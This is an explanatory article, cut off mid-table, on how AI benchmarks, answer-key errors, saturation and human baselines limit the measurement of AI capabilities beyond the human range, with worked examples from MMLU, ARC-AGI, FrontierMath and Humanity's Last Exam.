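# Measuring AI capabilities beyond the human range

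## What a benchmark is and how human limits enter it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress, companies quote the scores when they release a new system, and regulators use them too. People write most of the tasks and work out the correct answers, and the score of some group of people is commonly the mark to beat. This works well enough while the systems are weaker than the people who test them. Once a system gets nearly everything right, its score shows that it can do tasks as hard as those in the test, but not how much more it might be able to do.

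To measure AI capabilities beyond the human range, researchers have tried harder exams, tasks timed against human professionals, scales that combine many tests into one, matches between systems, unsolved problems, and measures of how well a system predicts text. All of these still depend on human ability in some way, so it helps to understand first how that dependence arises.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older test, usually known as MMLU, that shows the parts of a benchmark clearly. It is for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and professional medicine. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Each MMLU item has four options,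 and the answer key records which one counts as correct. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of items on which the system picks the option in the key, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Other benchmarks use different kinds of key, and in a programming test the key may be a small program that runs the system's code to see whether it works.

### Three places where people set the range

Human limits first enter a benchmark through its tasks. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Exams like these are used to sort students and admit people to professions, so their hardest questions are roughly at the limit of what a well-prepared candidate can answer. Such questions cannot show whether a system knows more medicine than any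 doctor.

A benchmark also needs answers, and an ordinary exam question can be included only if somebody knows its answer. But test writers can work as a group, with textbooks and plenty of time, while the test-taker works alone. A benchmark can therefore be well beyond any single person's ability and still lie within what people collectively know.

People also provide the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two figures. Workers without special training, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%, and the estimated expert level was about 89.8%. For the expert figure, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of each source exam where they could find it (around 87% for the medical questions) and made an educated guess where they could not. The result is not any actual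 person's score, since hardly anyone is near the top in medicine, law, accounting and physics at once. Unlike the tasks and the key, a baseline does not cap what a system can score, but it affects how people interpret the score. Whether a system that passes the baseline should be called "superhuman" depends on who took the test and under what conditions.

### Solving a task and checking a solution

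A test can still include problems that its writers cannot solve. For example, factoring a number of several hundred digits that is the product of two large primes is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can quickly multiply two proposed primes and check the result. Someone who cannot factor the number can therefore set the problem and mark answers without error.

A more practical example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) describes it, the system receives existing code and a description of a problem, writes a change to the code, and succeeds if the result runs and passes a set of tests. The change doesn't have to resemble what a human programmer would have written, so a solution better than any programmer's would also pass if the tests are sound. However, OpenAI has reported that many of the tasks systems often fail have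 tests that reject working solutions, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026).

A benchmark can include problems that humans cannot solve only if the answers can still be checked. This is often possible for proofs and programs, but mostly not for legal strategy or the management of a long project. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In real workplaces, the goal may change during the work, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. Lee adds that employers have the same difficulty judging human workers, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the nature of the work than from AI.

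The distinction also bears on how long people can go on writing harder items. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the usefulness of an item as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading systems. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how predictable the item has already become, for instance because it appeared in training data. The function φ has a single peak at zero, where difficulty matches ability. Items far from that point are useless because the leading systems either all solve them or all fail. As c rises, the difficulty at which items are useful rises with it, and people have to write new, harder items.

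Many people can write easy and moderately difficult items. Writing a hard one requires someone to work near the limit of what people in the field can do, guess what will still be difficult for a system that has mastered the rest, and supply an answer that others can verify. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of an item rises more and more steeply with its difficulty. Their supporting data, from the vendor micro1 on more than a thousand credentialed professionals, describe the market for expert labour, not the price of individual questions. It still seems right that harder items cost more, but tasks without an independent check have a more serious problem. If nobody can verify the answer to an item at the level current systems have reached, a valid item can't be produced at any price.

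### Faulty items and the ceiling

Test questions and answer keys contain mistakes. Somebody copies the wrong letter into the key, leaves out a line when copying a question from a textbook, or writes two options that mean the same thing. A system that answers such an item correctly may get no credit, so the test's ceiling, the highest score it can award in practice, falls below 100%.

Suppose we compare two very good systems on a 500-item test whose answer key is wrong for 30 items (6%). System A solves 97% of the 470 sound items and system B solves 99.5%. Both also answer the 30 faulty items correctly but get no credit for them, because their answers don't match the key.

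| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 470 sound items | 97% | 99.5% |
| Sound items missed (expected number) | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Faulty items lost | 30 | 30 |
| Score on the whole test | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Standard error of the score | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |

A makes six mistakes for every one that B makes, which is a very large difference in work where each mistake matters. But their scores differ by 2.35 points, and both systems seem to fail on six to nine items in a hundred.

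Whether the gap counts as real depends on its size relative to the standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For items marked right or wrong, it equals √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of items. The standard error of the gap between two systems is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 1.7 points. The gap is therefore only 1.4 standard errors wide, and by the usual convention a difference must be about two standard errors to count as real. On 500 items without faults, the gap between the same two systems would be 3.0 standard errors. The faulty items narrow the gap slightly and, because they look like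 genuine failures, increase the standard error considerably.

An analyst can still recover the information by comparing the systems item by item, which Miller recommends when both have answered the same questions. The 30 faulty items then cancel, because both systems lose them, and the gap in the example comes to roughly 2.9 to 3.5 standard errors, depending on how far the two systems' mistakes coincide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also averages over repeated answers to the same question, which lets a researcher detect differences several times smaller. But these methods need the results for each item, which a table of total scores does not contain. Pairing also helps little at the very top of the scale, where a flawless third system would score 94% and differ from B on two or three items out of 500, about 1.5 standard errors even in the paired comparison.

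### MMLU from 2020 to 2025

MMLU went through most of this in about five years. Hendrycks and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks had stopped being useful so quickly. Systems passed the human baseline on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and they reached roughly human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after it was released. MMLU tested knowledge that people have to study to acquire, and its makers thought it likely to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

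Early systems had a lot of room to improve. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller system with extra training on other question sets, reached 48.9%. Lee reports that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and that GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI listed 90.2% for GPT-4.1, 90.8% for GPT-4.5 and 91.8% for o1, all above the old estimate of expert level. Companies then stopped reporting the score, and Lee presumes they did so because it had stopped rising.

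Errors in the answer key explain much of why MMLU scores stopped rising. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some questions had a wrong answer in the key, while others had no correct option, had several, or left out information needed to answer them. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" of a text that the test does not include. In one logic question, the key marks one formula correct and another wrong, though they differ only by a pair of redundant brackets. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions reviewed were faulty.

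Virology is a real example of this ceiling. Ten leading systems of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Their ranking also changed. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from eighth to a tie for first, and GPT-4 fell from near the top to last. Only 43 sound questions were left in the sample, and three answers separate first from last, so the change in ranking may be partly due to chance, but the rise in scores is far too large to be explained that way.

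With about 6.5% of items faulty, Lee puts the highest honest score near 93% and suggests that differences among recent systems, which all score between 88% and 93%, could be random noise. Sampling noise is probably the smaller problem. The test portion of MMLU has 14,079 items, so by Miller's formula a score around 90% has a standard error of only a quarter of a point. If OpenAI ran the full set, the 1.6-point gap between GPT-4.1 and o1 is more than four standard errors. The gap might reflect knowledge, luck with ambiguous questions, or details of the testing procedure. For example, OpenAI's table gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 85.7%, three points below Lee's figure for GPT-4o. Adding more items would not remove errors of that kind.

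The gap might also reflect memorization. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found systems that matched the key at least as often on faulty items as on sound ones. A system that reproduces a wrong answer may have been trained on the question and its key. Systems can also match the key on unclear questions by chance, so this result suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. Still, it means that a score near or above the ceiling need not be a sign of ability. Correcting the key also depends on human judgment. Gema's reviewers agreed perfectly on whether formal logic questions were faulty, but only moderately well on virology questions.

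### How common saturation is

MMLU is saturated, meaning that leading systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests designed to stay hard for years now saturate within months. To see how general the pattern is, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that major developers use in their own reports. They analysed 14 properties of each benchmark that might affect saturation, including age, size, language, answer format and method of construction.

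Their definition requires that the best systems be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The systems may all be stuck at the same modest score, and a new kind of system may spread the scores out again. The definition does not involve human baselines, so a test remains useful after systems pass the human score if they still differ clearly from one another.

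Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation using its five best scores. They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from 2025, had an index of 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

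"Nearly half" is thus a fair summary of the study, but the figure is less certain than it looks. The index uses the best observed score in place of the maximum, so it measures how closely the top scores cluster, not how near they are to 100%. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its best systems score only about 79%. The standard error is also unusually large. Because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as about 22. With all 500 in the formula, the same scores would give an index of about 0.14, which is in the low-saturation band. Switching between the two formulas hardly changes the ranking of the benchmarks (the correlation is 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The study is therefore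 better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

Age and size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation. About 43% of benchmarks from the latest two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that is not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the saturation formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

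Tests assembled by experts held up better than others of similar age, and a few, such as BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still separated systems after long use. But older tests were more often crowdsourced, so the effects of age and authorship are hard to separate. Keeping the test data secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. The result fits the explanation that Akhtar and colleagues favour, which is that developers who work towards a fixed kind of test for years will bring their systems close to the top score even if they never see the questions. Free-form answers did no better than multiple choice. If expert authorship does help, then how long a benchmark stays useful depends on the people whose ability the systems are overtaking.

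A saturated test may still provide information about ability, because a score records only whether a system solved each item and leaves out how the system approached it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to predict how new models would do on harder items, using only correct solutions to items that the best earlier models had all solved. The method that worked best had a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, it cut the prediction error by a factor of 5.3.

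The baseline for comparison was weak because it assigns every new model the average ability of its predecessors, which will tend to be too low while models keep improving. The method was less reliable in earlier periods. For mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The method also needs data from earlier models whose ability on harder items is already known, so somebody still has to write those items.

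## Human baselines and what passing them shows

AI systems usually pass a test's human baseline well before they saturate the test, and developers and journalists often call this "human-level" or "superhuman" performance. But a baseline is the result of an experiment on people. Whoever runs it has to decide who takes the test, how much to pay them, how long they get, which tools they may use, and how to combine their answers into one number. These decisions can change the baseline by tens of points.

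### How design choices move the baseline

The puzzle test ARC-AGI has an unusually well-documented human baseline. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *H-ARC*. Together, the participants attempted all 800 public puzzles. Each participant got $10, plus $1 for solving a randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately. After a practice puzzle and a quiz, most people received five puzzles, with three attempts and no time limit for each. On average, ten to twelve people tried each puzzle.

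The puzzles come in two sets of 400, a "training" set and a harder "evaluation" set. People solved 76.2% of the first and 64.2% of the second on average, but the same experiment gives several other figures that could also pass for the human score:

| How the answers are counted | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, up to two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
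| Average, up to three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one participant solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A system that solved 70% of the evaluation set in three attempts would beat the average participant but still be far behind the participants as a group. The group figure combines different people's successes, so it depends heavily on how many people tried each puzzle. If ten people each have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, and succeed or fail independently, at least one of them will solve it 97% of the time. Individual results also varied widely around the average. A third of the people who took evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none.

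About a quarter of the evaluation participants dropped out before the end. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range is slightly wider than the gap between the average scores on the two puzzle sets.

How long people get to look at a picture can decide whether an AI system beats them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Each participant answered questions under four viewing conditions. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score, but only 6 beat the second.

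Readers usually can't tell under what conditions a benchmark's human baseline was measured, though hardly any benchmark would use an 80-millisecond glimpse. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Just over half had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, while participants in the new study reached only 61% under the most generous conditions. The two scores come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, and Kang and colleagues also suggest that some details were too small to see on a screen without zooming in.

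Test conditions matter just as much for AI systems. In October 2026, the news outlet EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series, with the standard software that the test's operator uses to connect models to the tasks. With a different adapter, it scored 99.9%. The choice of software would therefore determine whether the model passed a human baseline between those two scores.

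*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

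### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a collection of original and very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, created the benchmark and held a competition at MIT in 2025 to measure how well people do on it. About forty people took part in eight teams of four or five. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and the others were specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards a PhD. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. Participants could use the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team for help. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

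Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, because no mathematician knows as many fields as a language model. So it picked seven general questions that a strong undergraduate could attempt and sixteen advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, to suit the specialists present.

The teams each solved three to six questions (13% to 26%) and averaged 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved five, or about 22%. If a question counts as solved when at least one team got it right, the human score rises to about 35%. The model solved no question that every team had missed.

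The model beat the average team by less than one question. On a test of 23 items, a score of 22% has a standard error of almost 9 points, so it was reasonable for Epoch AI to call the two results roughly equal. The team average may also understate human ability, since no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. The pooled figure overstates it, because people had up to eight tries at a question while the model had one. Epoch AI put human performance on these questions between the average and the pooled figure, at about 20% to 30%.

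Applying this to the whole benchmark was harder, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match, the average team rose to about 30% and the pooled teams to 52%. Its often quoted baseline of 30% to 50% comes from these figures. But the same reweighting gave an estimate of 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubted the method. If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the baseline would be nearer 15% to 27%.

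The teams also had little time. A team of five had about one person-hour per question, whereas Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The competition therefore shows what good mathematicians can do in an afternoon, which is probably much less than they could do in a month.

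AI systems have since far exceeded these scores. Epoch AI later added a harder set of research problems, Tier 4, on which the best system scored about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 gives the unrounded figure as 97.6% in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). That matches solving 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because every problem in it had by then been solved by at least one AI system. This is a pooled score, like the 35% for the human teams.

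These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 baseline. The competition used only questions from the easier tiers, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If the competition questions were typical, nine or ten of the 23 had errors, which may have lowered the scores of both the teams and the model. Still, a team with one person-hour per problem seems very unlikely to score near 98% on Tier 4.

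### What "superhuman" can mean

A system is superhuman in the strict sense if it does better than the best people measured on a named task under stated conditions. Chess programs clearly qualify, since the best are rated about 3700 and the strongest human player about 2840. Most cases are less clear. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Few people can read an X-ray, so CheXNet was better than nearly everyone on Earth, but it was not superhuman in the strict sense because it did not beat the fourth radiologist.

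Cost also matters. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI puzzles, well above either human average, but it tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. A person could do one for about $5. Whether o3 had overtaken people at these puzzles depends on whether the stated conditions include a budget.

Loose claims of this kind were common before chatbots became popular. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test. Systems had passed the human score on both. On SuperGLUE, the leading systems were ahead on six of ten tasks. But on almost all the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the systems' questions, in one case 3%. These people were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, though pay for some tasks was unreported. Declerck and colleagues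 suspect that the lowest rate helps explain one of the larger gaps between people and systems.

The testers also combined people's answers in different ways. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, while one used the average of individual scores. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the actual difference is smaller, but it can still exceed the margin by which a system is reported to beat humans.

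Faulty answer keys can also lower the human baseline. In one SuperGLUE item, a passage explains that shower gel is a good substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar items may have learned patterns that lead it to the expected answer. Declerck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that nobody had good evidence of superhuman language ability, and that the same flaws made it impossible to show that people were still ahead. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but the old human scores are still unreliable.

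### Calibrating scales to the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different questions, and scores without a measure of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues propose replacing the human score on each benchmark with scales defined relative to the whole world population. They start from five collections of test questions with published success rates, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model then rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning and specialised knowledge, using written descriptions of each level.

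The people who took these tests are not representative of humanity. PISA, for example, tests 15-year-olds. Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by estimating the result for each group separately and weighting the groups by their share of the population, a technique called post-stratification. Suppose 80% of the people who tried a question are graduates, and that graduates solve it 60% of the time and non-graduates 30% of the time. The raw success rate is 54%. If only 10% of the population are graduates, the corrected rate is 33%.

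*Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, an abstract of a talk on the project, compares its validation to this polling technique. Pollsters need some data from each kind of person, but for much of the world no such test results exist. Romero and colleagues use a language model to fill this gap, assuming that it has learned a great deal about human populations from its training text. The model receives the question and its answer, a description of the people tested, their success rate, and a description of the target population. It then estimates the target population's success rate, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after they leave school.

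The estimated rate *p* becomes a difficulty level, L = −log_B(*p*), where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can solve a level-1 question, one in a hundred a level-2 question and one in a thousand a level-3 question. A system that can solve level-3 reasoning questions can do what one person in a thousand can do, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

To check the estimates, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked for the rates among everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's rates unchanged. On TIMSS, which mixes countries and subjects, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's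 own rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions worse. Estimating a rate for the whole world is harder still, and nobody has the true figures to check it against.

The estimates also suggest that the levels are unevenly spaced. On the scale for the volume of material in a question, the number of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 32 with each level. For knowledge the factor is about 5, and for comprehension it is close to 1, so higher-rated questions were hardly harder for people.

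This kind of scale improves on "the human average" because it distinguishes common abilities from rare ones, but it can't reach far beyond the human range. With a base of 10, one person in ten billion could answer a level-10 question, and there are only about eight billion people. Test results stop being informative long before that level, because a question that one person in a million can solve will look impossible in almost any sample.

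### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that better sampling of people would not solve the main problem. They compare human tests for AI to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero doesn't mean that it is dead. Similarly, test makers calibrate an intelligence test or a professional exam on a particular group of people, so its scores may mean something else, or nothing, for a language model.

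They call the missing property measurement invariance. Let ξ be the ability a test is meant to measure, X the answers, F their distribution, and *g* a group of test-takers. The test is invariant for that group if F(X | ξ = y, *g*) = F(X | ξ = y). In words, test-takers with the same ability should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic word problem in English breaks this rule for a child who is good at arithmetic but reads little English.

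To check whether a test measures the same ability in people and language models, psychologists often model the answer to item *i* as X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i, where ξ is the ability, α_i is a fixed offset, λ_i measures how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and ε_i is noise. If α_i or λ_i clearly differ between the two groups, equal scores do not show equal ability. Sühr and colleagues apply this kind of check to a personality test and find that the test fails. It is also unclear which AI systems should be in the comparison group. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of the same few originals.

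*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, raises a more practical objection. Developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test, solve them in general form themselves, and build the solution into a program. The program then gets a high score without the flexibility that the test is meant to detect. A system may also reach the right answer by a route the test's author did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) observes that most AI studies report accuracy and assume that it is a good guide to the underlying ability. In the case of FrontierMath, 量子位 reports that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

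Romero and colleagues agree that many existing comparisons are misleading, but they want to keep people as the reference. They argue that policymakers and the public need to know which human jobs AI could do, and have a rough sense of what people can do. Romero and colleagues' scales also rely on the claim that questions which are harder for people tend to be harder for AI. They cite work on addition and anagrams in which language models' success rates fell as the problems got harder for people.

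Evidence from images suggests that people and models find some of the same questions difficult. Kang and colleagues found that models which read the image and question together tended to miss the same items as people who could look freely, more often than their accuracy alone would predict. But each of the 20 models also solved between 32 and 71 items that most of these people got wrong, and people solved many that individual models missed. A person and a model can therefore get the same score by answering quite different sets of questions correctly.

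Sühr and colleagues' objection is sound when someone infers a human trait from a model's test score. A client can learn something about a human lawyer from a high mark in the bar exam because people who pass it usually have other skills that the exam does not test. A language model may get the same mark without those skills. The objection is weaker when the claim is only about the task. If a program finds the correct answer to a hard mathematics problem, it has solved the problem, whether or not "mathematical ability" means the same thing in a program as in a person. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data, and they want researchers to develop new measures based on how AI systems actually differ.

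### What follows when a system passes

Passing a baseline shows only that the system scored higher than a particular group of people on particular questions under particular conditions. In 2025, o4-mini-medium solved about as many of 23 hard problems as a typical team of strong mathematicians did in an afternoon. The result did not show that the model was the better mathematician, that it would outscore the teams if they had a month, or that it could choose a problem worth working on. A baseline also marks only one point on the test's scale and gives no unit for measuring further progress, so a system that scores ten points above it might be slightly better than the people tested or vastly better.

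Some benchmarks keep the old human score as a marker. Declerck and colleagues found that by 2023 the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD. The baseline still showed when a system had passed it, but it no longer helped to compare the top systems.

Another response is to compare systems with stronger human performers. MMLU came with a score for untrained workers and a much higher estimate for experts, which served as a second baseline once systems had passed the first. Epoch AI similarly compared o4-mini-medium with both the average team and all eight teams combined. Researchers can keep raising the baseline by using better specialists, larger groups and more time, at rising cost, until they reach the best that people can do together.

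Test-makers can also use unsolved problems, which require no human score for comparison. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so solving any of them would put a system ahead of the human record on that problem. In the first test, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other systems solved none.

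## Tasks made hard on purpose

Most test makers write questions whose answers they already know. They make their tests hard by asking for rarer knowledge, requiring more steps, enlarging a puzzle, discarding questions that current models can solve, or choosing tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. Few go as far as Adamczewski and Bloom, who used only unsolved problems.

### Rarer facts, longer chains and larger puzzles

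Perhaps a few dozen specialists know how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. A question about it is hard for nearly everyone, and the answer may appear once in a language model's training data or not at all. Test makers can collect such questions from many fields into an exam that no single person could pass, even though specialists collectively know the answers.

Adding steps makes a task harder without requiring rare knowledge. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ.

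| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A test of a few hundred single-step items would probably be too small to distinguish a system with 99% success from one with 99.9%. On chains of 100 steps, their success rates differ by more than 50 points. Long tasks can therefore separate systems that look equal on short ones, even if a person would find every step easy. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects one. Real systems sometimes check their work, so their scores on long tasks also depend on how well they recover from mistakes.

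Testers can make puzzles as large as they like. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Nobody would finish the 20-disk puzzle by hand, but a short program can check every move, so no experts are needed to grade the answer. However, the method is the same at every size, so a larger puzzle only tests whether a system that has to write out each move can keep applying it for longer. A system that may run code needs only about a dozen lines.

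Puzzles such as Sudoku can be made harder by enlarging the grid, which enormously increases the number of possibilities but leaves a finished grid easy to check. Even so, a high score would mainly show skill at Sudoku, and specialised programs are already very good at it.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses questions that require rare knowledge and were screened against current models. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe collecting questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question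 could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors had to write original questions with a single clear answer that a web search would not quickly turn up. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Contributors could also write questions on very specific topics, including trivia and local customs.

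Before a question could go to reviewers, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

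Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributors improve it. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, because the material was so specialised. In a second round, organisers and reviewers chose the questions to include. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the current version has 2,500. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model has been fitted to the public questions.

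In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. All three had been used in the filter, so their low scores were partly due to the method. They scored above zero because models answer inconsistently and sometimes solved a question they had missed before. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, is a fairer check because it was not part of the filter. It scored only 8.5% on the questions without images, so the exam was hard for models in general, not just those in the filter.

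Scores then rose quickly. Phan and colleagues report 25.3% for GPT-5, which came out later in 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. That was slightly below the 50% that the exam's makers had thought it plausible models would pass by the end of 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%.

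### Why filtering concentrates mistakes

Selecting questions that models fail favors questions with wrong answer keys. If a model answers such a question correctly, the software will record a failure and count the question as hard.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have a wrong answer key, and no model's answer ever matches a wrong key by accident. All 50 faulty questions then survive the filter. The better the filtering model is, the fewer of the 950 sound questions survive.

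| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
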